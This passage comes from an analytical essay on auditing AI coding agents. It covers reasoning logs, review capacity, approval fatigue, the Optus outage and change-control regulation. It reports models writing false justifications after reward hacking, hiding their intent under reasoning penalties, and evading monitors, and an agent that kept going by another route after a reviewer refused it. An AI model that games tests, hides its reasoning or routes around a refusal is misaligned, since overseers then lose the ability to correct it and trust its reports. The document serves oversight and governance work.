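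But a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers put hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often invented a justification. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares such reasoning to a "defense attorney" arguing for a conclusion already reached. Those models are old now, and the measure may be too harsh, since Exame also reports work by Zaman and Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them.

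Training can make a model's written reasoning even less reliable as audit evidence. OpenAI found that penalising models for "bad thoughts" in their reasoning left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the models hide their intent. An auditor who read only that reasoning might think the model had improved far more than it had.

OpenAI recommends against putting strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning. Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read the reasoning, according to its Gemini 4 Argon safety report, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. A company can make a similar mistake on a smaller scale if it keeps adjusting an agent until its explanations satisfy the compliance team. The explanations may improve without any change in the agent's behaviour.

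Plausible reasoning can also mislead whoever checks the log. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked the logs of another, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the logs that contained a violation when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish the number of logs or explain why the miss rate rose. Two models from one family may also miss the same problems. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

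Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their log, partly because its form changes from model to model and providers may prohibit customers from storing it. That seems too strict where a provider allows storage, since an agent that writes down its plan to cheat gives investigators a valuable lead. A sensible compromise is to store the reasoning separately and look at the actions first. Investigators can then use the reasoning to decide where to search, and rely on commands, files and test results to establish what happened.

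### Secrets, privacy and retention

A log of everything an agent reads will soon contain passwords and tokens. A full log of the PocketOS session would have included the token that allowed the deletion, and anyone who could read the log could have used it. The recorder should therefore remove these secrets before it computes the hash, because removing them afterwards would break the hash chain. It can store a hash of each token in its place, so the log still shows which token the agent used. If a secret does get into the log, the company should replace that secret at once.

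Patient data is harder to handle because a hospital may have to delete a patient's details, while the audit trail depends on nobody deleting anything. The usual solution is to keep only hashes in the chain and store the encrypted contents elsewhere. The company can then erase the contents without breaking the chain.

A plain hash doesn't hide information that is easy to guess. If patient numbers have ten digits, there are only 10 billion possibilities, and a computer can hash them all within minutes and look for a match. Adding a long random value to each number before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps the random value secret and deletes it along with the data.

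Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. The software derives these keys from one key for the whole batch. Destroying one entry's key therefore doesn't erase the entry, because anyone with the batch key can recreate the destroyed key. To erase an entry, the company has to re-encrypt whatever it still needs from the batch and then destroy the batch key. A court that obtains the batch key can also read the whole batch. Whether destroying a key counts as deletion under privacy law depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining hashes and timestamps reveal.

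Figuera's published receipts hide their contents, but anyone can see which service signed each one and which receipts share a token. A competitor might learn from this how often a company's agents use a particular supplier.

The law sets minimum retention periods for some systems, but the product's life is often a better guide. A hospital may use a pump for ten years or more and could discover a fault in its dose check in the final year, so the manufacturer needs to keep the approvals, test results, hashes and provenance for at least that long. It could delete routine transcripts much sooner, which would reduce the private data at risk.

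During long storage, the manufacturer has to keep the decryption keys, the software that reads the old formats and a second copy of the contents in another place. If it loses the contents, the anchored hash will still prove that a record existed, but nobody will be able to tell what it contained.

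## What human reviewers can still check

An audit trail can show who approved a change and when, but not whether that person understood it. Understanding a change takes time, and agents can now produce changes much faster than people can read them.

### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that approval loses its meaning once agents outpace reviewers. An approver needs authority, the formal right to make the decision. The approver also needs capacity, which means being able to work out, in the time available, what the change does and how it could fail. If a decision D goes ahead and nobody had both, the result is a responsibility vacuum:

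vacuum(D) ⇔ D occurred, and no entity E had both authority over D and capacity for D

Whether a reviewer can properly verify every change depends on how quickly changes arrive and how long each takes to check. Suppose a reviewer at the pump manufacturer has six hours a day for reviews and needs 20 minutes per change, which is enough time for 18 changes a day. If developers submit 15 a day, the reviewer can understand all of them. If agents raise the number to 200, the reviewer has only 1.8 minutes for each. The reviewer still has to approve every change, but will probably check only whether the tests passed.

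Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. If a pump then gives an overdose, everyone has followed the procedure and the reviewer can point to the passing tests, but nobody can explain why the change was safe. The test results may rest on the agent's own report. In one of their examples, a program accepts any output that contains the words "tests: pass", even if the agent never ran a test.

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is a model without data. They say it needs none, because for any fixed H, some G exceeds it. That is true, but a company can't tell from this whether G already exceeds H for its own reviewers. They also claim, without measurements, that review stops working past a threshold instead of getting gradually worse.

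The model also assumes that every change needs its own approval. A reviewer free to divide the six hours could spend 20 minutes on each of 15 changes that affect a dose and barely look at 185 edits to help text, so the vacuum would cover only the help text.

Their most disputable claim is that adding automated checks makes the problem worse, because reviewers look at the green ticks instead of the code. But a check that confirms the unit of every weight also means the reviewer doesn't have to look for unit errors. If such checks cut the reading time from 20 minutes to 12, H rises from 18 to 30. Reviewers might use the saved time to read more changes, or they might approve changes sooner. Even if they understand less, the pumps could become safer, since the checks catch faults that people miss.

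### A company that doubled its output

Some of the missing data comes from a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI adoption probably doesn't explain the whole increase, and the paper's more cautious estimate is that it multiplied pull requests by about 1.5.

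The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

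The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This fits Romanchuk and Bondar's account, in which reviewers have a fixed capacity for careful review and approve the rest without it. However, some of the approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for changes that used AI, and to 46% for other changes.

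Yet developers at the company that He and colleagues studied didn't later revert a larger share of changes. Perhaps the lost reviews had prevented few serious failures. Researchers had doubts about review long before agents arrived, and a 2015 paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford was titled "Code reviews do not find bugs". In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and a company loses some of this benefit when an AI reviewer takes over, even if the AI catches the same bugs.

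Reverts are also a coarse measure, and He and colleagues warn that they miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A pump fault that matters in one of 50,000 infusions could stay in use for months before anyone thought of reverting the change that caused it. The share of changes reverted held steady, but developers made more changes, so the total number of bad changes still grew, and each developer's reverts rose about 1.4 times. The study is good evidence that this company avoided a sudden collapse in quality, but the company's customer-support software is a poor guide to what a hospital could tolerate.

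### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Reviewers can miss faults even when they have enough time. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it. Another is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as the loss of attention that follows when a tool keeps asking people to click "approve".

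*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of reviewers' reviews. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

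Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers who find fewer faults will also comment less, and the agents were improving during the study. Without a measure of the code's quality, it is hard to distinguish habituation from justified trust.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, so the right answer was to refuse. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, did. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

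Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no systems of their own at risk. The commands were also obviously dangerous. A person may be more useful when the danger depends on something the classifier doesn't know, such as which server the newborn ward depends on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

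Higher stakes don't necessarily make people more careful, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. For six of seven kinds of agent action, those who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving the action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they suggest that a company can't assume that engineers who review code carefully also check what an agent does on a live server.

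Many approval requests give reviewers little to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent proceed without asking for approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

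People seem more willing to object when they can see what they are deciding. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Most individual requests are probably harmless, and a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so the gap may overstate the difference in attention. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands.

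### The Optus emergency-call outage

People running a slower process can also miss a required step. On 18 September 2025, firewall work at the Australian phone company Optus blocked most emergency calls in several states and territories for almost 14 hours. Of 605 attempts to reach the emergency line, 455 failed. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports that two deaths were related to calls that didn't connect.

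Optus had asked its contractor, Nokia, to lock a gateway that carried calls. Engineers are supposed to redirect traffic before locking a gateway, but this time they didn't. Ordinary calls soon took another route, but most emergency calls did not.

TelSoc's *News and Events* describes the independent review by Kerry Schott, which found at least ten mistakes. Optus's instructions didn't clearly mention redirecting the traffic. Nokia then chose a procedure from 2022 that left out this step, although engineers had used a newer one at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three Nokia employees reviewed the old procedure, according to an Optus submission quoted in iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*, but none caught the omission. Nokia also classified the work as having "no impact", which let it skip a deeper engineering review.

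Later checks failed too. Alerts began within minutes, but Nokia dismissed the first as a side effect of the planned work. Engineers missed a rise in failed calls, and the national totals used to monitor emergency calls hid the regional failure. Five customers rang Optus to say they couldn't reach the emergency line, but the operators followed a script and escalated none of the calls.

Schott blamed a lack of care and of discipline in following procedures. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a software engineer's blog post, objects that the engineers followed the chosen and reviewed procedure exactly as written. It also criticises Schott for not explaining why the wrong procedure looked right to them. The criticism is fair, because blaming the people closest to the failure doesn't tell a company what to change. One engineer had even decided to isolate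 the firewall as a precaution, although none of the six previous upgrades of that type had needed it.

The three reviews added little protection because all three people read the same document, and a missing step is harder to notice than a wrong one. Rovai's two checks had a similar weakness because they shared one list of definitions. An automated rule that refused to lock a gateway while it was still carrying traffic would have been more reliable than a fourth reviewer.

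The outage also shows a limit of Romanchuk and Bondar's model. The public accounts don't say how much time the reviewers had, but nobody has suggested that they faced hundreds of changes a day. Keeping G below H gives people the chance to understand a change, but they may not use it. The Australian regulator took Optus to court in July 2026 over 1,005 alleged breaches (ACMA, 2026).

### Alternatives to approving every change

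Romanchuk and Bondar offer three ways out of the vacuum. A company can slow its agents to the speed of its reviewers, make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, or let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation. At 20 minutes per change, reading 200 changes a day would take 12 reviewers. That may be worth paying for changes that affect a dose, and the law may require a person for some decisions anyway. For the rest, a company can use people in other ways:

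| Approach | What the person decides | What makes it more than a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Advance approval of a class | Which kinds of change may ship unread | Limits that software enforces, and an expiry date |
| One owner for a batch or system | Whether releases may continue | Evidence, time and the power to stop them |
| Random audits | Whether the fault rate is acceptable | Random selection and a known catch rate |
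| Escalation of exceptions | Whether an unusual change may proceed | Few cases, clear information and a refusal that holds |
| Drills | Whether staff can still do the work | Realistic faults, with the agents switched off |

### Approving a class in advance

A reviewer can study one kind of change thoroughly and then let later changes of that kind through, as Meta does with approved scripts. Some coding tools apply the same idea within a single task by asking the user to approve the agent's plan instead of each step (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 2026).

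Approval of a class of actions is only as good as the limits of the class. According to Anthropic, many users have written standing rules that let its agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything. At Optus, a dangerous change got less scrutiny because it was classed as "no impact".

Software should therefore decide whether a change belongs to the class, using facts that the agent can't edit. The pump manufacturer might approve changes to help text in advance, but only in files that the dose software never reads. Before signing, the approver should see which of last quarter's changes the rule would have allowed, including any that later caused problems. The approval should end after a fixed period or after the first serious fault, so that someone has to review the evidence again.

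### One owner for a batch or system

Naming one person as the owner of a day's 200 changes doesn't help that person understand them, so by Romanchuk and Bondar's definition the owner still lacks the capacity to answer for each one. Ownership works only if the owner instead decides whether the agents, tests and release process are reliable enough to keep running, a question one person can study in depth.

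The owner also has to decide whether to accept the total risk. If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident, a batch of 200 has an 18% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.999^200). An owner who can't accept that figure needs the authority to shrink the batch, demand better tests or stop the releases, because otherwise the role only determines who gets blamed.

An owner needs regular evidence, such as audit results, near misses and the share of changes that nobody has read. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. The company should also keep the changes in a batch separate, so that engineers can remove a faulty one without undoing the others.

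### Random audits

An audit replaces a quick glance at every change with a careful reading of a few. Suppose 1% of the agents' changes contain a fault. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

At 200 changes a day, the agents produce 4,000 in 20 working days. In that time, one reviewer who reads 15 changes a day, at 20 minutes each, will review 300 of them and have an hour left over each day.

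The 95% assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor spots each one with probability q, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − 0.01q)^300:

| Chance of spotting a fault (q) | Chance that the audit finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 34% |

A clean audit means little unless the company knows how often its auditors catch faults. It can measure this by planting known faults, such as a dose limit of 50 instead of 5, in copies of real changes and blocking the pipeline from releasing those copies. The auditors should know that some changes contain planted faults, but not which ones.

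Someone outside the delivery team should use software to draw the audit sample after the changes merge, so that neither the developers nor the agents can prepare for it. The auditors shouldn't see the AI reviewer's verdict before reaching their own, because it could bias them. The company should also decide beforehand how many faults will stop releases, or a bad result may lead only to more discussion.

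Random audits measure the fault rate but prevent few faults. If 1% of the month's 4,000 changes were faulty, the sample would contain about three of the 40 or so faulty changes. The other 37 would stay in production until something else exposed them. The sample is likely to miss rarer faults entirely, as a small trial release does. Random audits suit help text and internal tools, and they can show whether a class of changes should keep its advance approval, but they can't replace a review of each change to a dose calculation.

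Companies can audit approvals as well as code. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals by the same person, and showing reviewers how their approval rate changes alongside later defects.

### Escalating exceptions

The reviewer in the example has an hour a day left after the audits, which is enough time to review three escalated changes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous.

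An agent that has misunderstood its task may not detect any ambiguity, so human review shouldn't depend only on the agent flagging a problem. The pipeline can also escalate any change that touches a listed file, exceeds a set size or produces an unexpected test result. At Optus, people raised the alarm, but the staff who heard it didn't pass it on. Someone has to be responsible for each alert until they have found its cause, even when planned work seems to explain it.

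The reviewer also needs to see the likely effect of the change. "Deletes the dose limits for 40 pumps, no backup" is much easier to judge than the command itself. A refusal has to apply to the outcome as well as the command. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests, only to see the agent continue by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent still stayed within the limit they had set. If a reviewer refuses to let an agent delete the dose limits, the pipeline should block every route to that deletion until a person lifts the refusal.

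Reviewing even three cases a day can become routine. If one escalated change in 200 is harmful, the reviewer will see one about every three months and may have stopped expecting it by then. Planted faults also help with this, because they give reviewers regular practice at rejecting changes and let the company see when reviewers' attention slips.

### Keeping skills alive

These approaches all depend on people who can still read the code and recognise a fault. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode these skills, and that the ability to check AI output is concentrated among experienced developers. Those developers learned partly by writing and repairing the kind of code that agents now handle, so a company that delegates all its routine work may have trouble replacing them. Some developers already guard against losing these skills. About half of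 those surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they choose to work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

A useful drill has a result that someone can check. The pump manufacturer could give an engineer an old version of the software in which a corrected weight doesn't trigger a new dose calculation. With the agents switched off, the engineer would have to find the fault, repair it and explain to a nurse what could have happened. Reading a manual wouldn't test this ability. Schott criticised an Optus crisis manual of more than 40 pages because nobody would read it in a crisis. According to Surfing Complexity, Schott preferred a small team of trained staff who can adapt as events unfold.

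It is unclear how often people need to practise, so a company has to set the interval from its own results. If engineers who found the planted fault in spring can't find a similar one in autumn, they need to practise more often, and the company should put less weight on their audits and approvals until they improve. The drills also have to fit into working hours, so if a reviewer already spends all six hours on audits and escalations, the company must either reduce the number of changes or hire another reviewer.

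## Where the rules require a person

A company can choose between approvals, audits and drills only where the law leaves it free to. The rules on software changes make four kinds of demand, and agents can meet some of them more easily than others:

| Demand | Example | Could a second agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person must act | A named expert certifies each batch of a medicine | No |
| An independent party must approve | A bank separates those who approve a change from those who make it | Possibly, depending on the wording and on who controls the agent |
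| Evidence must exist | A carmaker records which vehicles an update is for | Yes, if the record is accurate |
| A technology is excluded | A draft EU rule keeps language models out of critical steps in making medicines | No, because the rule would exclude a second language model too |

Many of these rules predate coding agents and don't mention them, so whether a second agent would be enough is mostly a matter of interpretation.

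### Status of the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), concern high-risk AI systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a coding agent, the provider would usually be an AI company and the deployer a business such as the pump manufacturer.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates don't depend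 on technical standards being ready.

A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption may not last long for an agent whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months. The Omnibus does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

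Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft and vehicles. Their own safety rules will incorporate its requirements, and the Omnibus moved machinery to the same arrangement. Medical devices stay under the Act, but the Commission can limit duties such as logging and human oversight where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

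### When a coding agent would be high-risk

Farrag and Saber (2026) point out in *Where Accountability Lives* that the Act does not automatically classify coding agents as high-risk. This seems right for an agent that only writes code in a repository, but it is less clear for one that acts on a live system.

AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Under the Omnibus, AI counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

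The pump's dose check is ordinary code that compares a number with a limit, and it doesn't become an AI system just because an agent wrote it. The agent stays in the manufacturer's pipeline, so it is hard to call the agent a component of the pump.

An agent that releases dose software that no person has read is probably not a safety component under the Act, because the definition still requires a component. One new paragraph treats AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" as safety components. Read alone, it might include this agent, which could kill a patient by writing a limit of 50 instead of 5, but the paragraph only limits an exemption. An agent that adjusted dose limits on pumps in use would be much closer to being part of the product.

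According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Commission says in draft guidelines from May 2026 that a provider can't rely on a general clause excluding high-risk uses if its own examples promote them. So an AI company that advertises its agent for controlling medical equipment could not exclude that use with a line in its terms of service.

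### Agents in critical digital infrastructure

The other way an agent could count as high-risk is through the list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Hospitals and bank payment systems are not in this category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the draft guidelines, the organisation using the AI must also be officially designated as a critical entity. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a data centre whose operator has been designated, but not at one whose operator hasn't.

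The draft counts AI as a safety component of infrastructure only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. A fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre qualifies, while tools that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or only provide cybersecurity do not. An AI system that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid does not qualify either. Its errors could affect the stability of the grid, but the European Commission considers the link to harm too indirect.

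By this reasoning, an agent that managed DNS records at AWS would probably not be high-risk, even though a fault in that work disrupted services for more than 14 hours. An agent that could change the fire alarm controller's settings might be high-risk, because the draft includes AI that controls or supervises another system with a safety function.

Emergency calls are a harder case. Firewall work at Optus blocked them without damaging any equipment, and people couldn't reach help. An agent that made the same mistake would meet the part of the new definition that concerns failures, but perhaps not the draft's physical integrity test. The Commission published the draft two months before the Omnibus changed the definition, so the final version may treat such cases differently.

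The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the EU AI Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. ADVANT Nctm notes that putting a person in charge of an agent doesn't by itself take the agent out of the high-risk category.

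### What the Act would require of a high-risk agent

Suppose a power company's agent monitors the grid for anomalies and can change the settings that shut down parts of it. If the agent is high-risk, four articles matter most, and the Omnibus amended none of them.

Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Six months is short, because a wrong shutdown setting might not matter until the next winter storm.

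The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Romanchuk and Bondar similarly require an approver to have both authority and capacity. The article doesn't mention time, but someone with 1.8 minutes per change arguably lacks the necessary support.

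Both articles refer to "natural persons", so a second agent can't be the overseer, though it could help by raising alarms. But neither article generally requires a person to approve each action. For remote biometric identification, the Act normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This suggests the legislators deliberately left other high-risk systems more freedom.

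The power company could therefore let the agent change some settings on its own while a trained person watches and can stop it. This supervision wouldn't be effective for commands that take effect within seconds and can't be undone. Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks and autonomy, so the company would probably need to delay such commands automatically or require approval before they run.

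### Change rules for EU financial firms

The AI Act lets financial firms meet some of its monitoring and record-keeping duties through financial law. The main EU law on these firms' technology risk is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers software changes whether or not AI is involved.

Article 9 of DORA requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their systems in a controlled way. The appropriate level of management must approve the change process. Article 17 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774, which supplements DORA, also requires firms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. Firms must have a procedure for abandoning a failed change, and must assess and approve emergency changes after they are implemented.

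The rule separates "functions" and doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each change. A bank could argue that its risk department may approve a class of routine changes in advance and have software confirm that each one qualifies. The risk department would have to control that software, including its policy and credentials. If the development team ran both the agent that writes changes and the one that approves them, the functions would not be separate, even if the agents used different accounts.

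It is less certain that a language model could make the approval decision itself. The wording doesn't prohibit it, but the bank would have to show its supervisor that the approval was independent. Nogueira and colleagues found that two agents on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so separate departments would not be enough if both relied on the same model's judgement. DORA also makes the firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk, however the firm approves individual changes.

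Some financial rules require human involvement. Kang cites the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy, which requires human participation or oversight when AI performs strategic functions such as approving loans, new accounts or transfers. Kang applies this requirement to agents that write the code for those functions. That is a cautious interpretation, but the policy, as Kang describes it, concerns AI that performs the functions itself, and it isn't clear that an agent writing a fixed rule for approving loans does so.

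### Financial reporting in the United States

Meta keeps code that falls under its financial-reporting controls out of RADAR, its automated review system. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 doesn't explicitly require this. Section 404 requires the management of a listed company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, and Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its reports, but neither section mentions code review.

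Separation of duties comes from the way companies and auditors apply the law. A developer who could change the program that calculates revenue and release it alone could also hide a fraud. US auditing standards therefore treat unauthorised program changes, and staff access that undermines separation of duties, as risks to the accounts.

Change controls also save auditors work. If an automated calculation passed its tests in an earlier year, an auditor may be able to rely on it without repeating every test, provided the calculation hasn't changed and the controls over program changes still work. An agent that can loosen those controls therefore weakens the evidence for every calculation they protect.

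The Act does not prohibit using a second agent as the approver. The company would have to show that the author can't influence this agent and that the agent stops unauthorised changes, for example by deliberately submitting some as a test. It might be easier to have a person approve the relatively few changes that affect the company's accounts.

The evidence can also have gaps. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether the review approved the change, so an auditor would need another record to establish approval.

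### Payment-card software

Companies that handle payment cards follow PCI DSS, a standard that the card industry enforces through contracts. Requirement 6.2.3 of version 4.0.1 calls for a review of custom software before release. If the company reviews the code manually, the reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author", and management must approve the result.

That condition applies only to manual reviews, so a company that relies entirely on automated review doesn't need a separate human reviewer under this clause. An AI reviewer could count as automated review, although an assessor might reasonably ask how well it finds security flaws.

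Requirement 6.5.1 applies in either case. Each change to a production system needs a stated reason, a record of its effect on security, tests, a way to recover from failure and documented approval by "authorized parties". The standard doesn't define these parties as people. A manager could perhaps approve a narrow class of changes in advance, but it seems hard to justify calling an agent an authorised party when nobody has limited what it may approve.

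Current coding tools differ on whether a person has to approve changes. Farrag and Saber distinguish whether a mechanism forces a check from whether a person performs it, two questions that companies often treat as one. Of the 18 mechanisms they examined, 15 force a check. Two of the four coding tools they studied require a person to act before a change merges. A third only advises a check, and the fourth lets an agent approve changes below a risk threshold that a person has set. Forcing a check would meet a rule that requires some review, but would not by itself meet a rule that requires a person to do the review.

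### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

US law gives medical device makers an unusually clear way to release changes without asking the regulator each time. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them.

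Suppose a pump uses an AI model to distinguish a blocked tube from a harmless rise in pressure, such as when a patient bends an arm. The manufacturer expects to retrain the model as it collects more recordings. FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends a plan in three parts:

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the plan allows | Retrain the model to reduce false alarms in adults |
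| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release | Detect all 300 blockages in a set of unseen recordings, with fewer false alarms than before |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | A missed blockage could delay a drug, so the old pressure limit stays as a backup |

The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market the pump. The FDA reviews them together and may ask for tighter limits or better tests. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model, run the agreed tests and release the new version without another submission. The manufacturer has to keep the results in its quality records and tell users about the change as the plan specifies.

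If the new version misses one of the 300 blockages, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to extend the model to newborns or change the dose limit, because the FDA never assessed those changes. Either change would normally need a new submission, as would most changes to the plan itself.

Agents make it important to limit the number of attempts. By the rule of three, detecting 300 blockages out of 300 supports a claim that the model misses fewer than 1%. A model that misses exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If an agent trains 20 such versions overnight and tests each on a fresh set of 300 recordings, the chance that at least one passes is

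1 − (1 − 0.99^300)^20 ≈ 63%

Reusing the same recordings would change the figure, but it would also let the agent adapt the model to the test. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep some recordings for a single final test.

The FDA's guidance covers changes that software implements automatically as well as those that people implement, but the manufacturer's own quality system still applies. Since February 2026, US rules have incorporated ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to record who authorises a product's release. This most naturally means that a person has to authorise each new version, even when the FDA doesn't have to. A manufacturer might argue that one signature can cover every version that passes the protocol, but that interpretation is riskier.

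The AI guidance wouldn't cover the pump's ordinary dose check, but Section 515C applies to devices more generally. The FDA published separate draft guidance for other devices in August 2024. A plan to "let an agent fix bugs" would still be too vague, since nobody could agree in advance on a test for every possible bug.

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider specified in the initial conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

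### Software updates in vehicles

Under UN Regulation 156, an approval authority examines a carmaker's software update management system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The regulation applies in the EU, Japan and other places that have adopted it, but not in the United States. This approval of the update process resembles the US military's continuous authorisation, in which an official approves the process that produces the releases.

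For each update, the carmaker must identify the target vehicles, check that the update is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects safety or any feature covered by the vehicle's approval. If it affects an approved feature, the approval authority may have to extend the approval first. The carmaker must also record the update's purpose, the software versions before and after it, and confirmation that it passed the required tests.

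The regulation also requires a vehicle to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway. The carmaker must prevent updates from being installed while the vehicle is being driven if that could be unsafe. Drivers must be told about the update beforehand and told afterwards whether it succeeded.

One clause explicitly requires a person. If completing an over-the-air update takes skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, the update may proceed only when someone with that skill is present or in control of the process. For other updates, the regulation doesn't require a human approver or an approver separate from the author. An agent could therefore prepare and release a routine update under a certified process, although the separate standards for safety-related software might still require independent checks.

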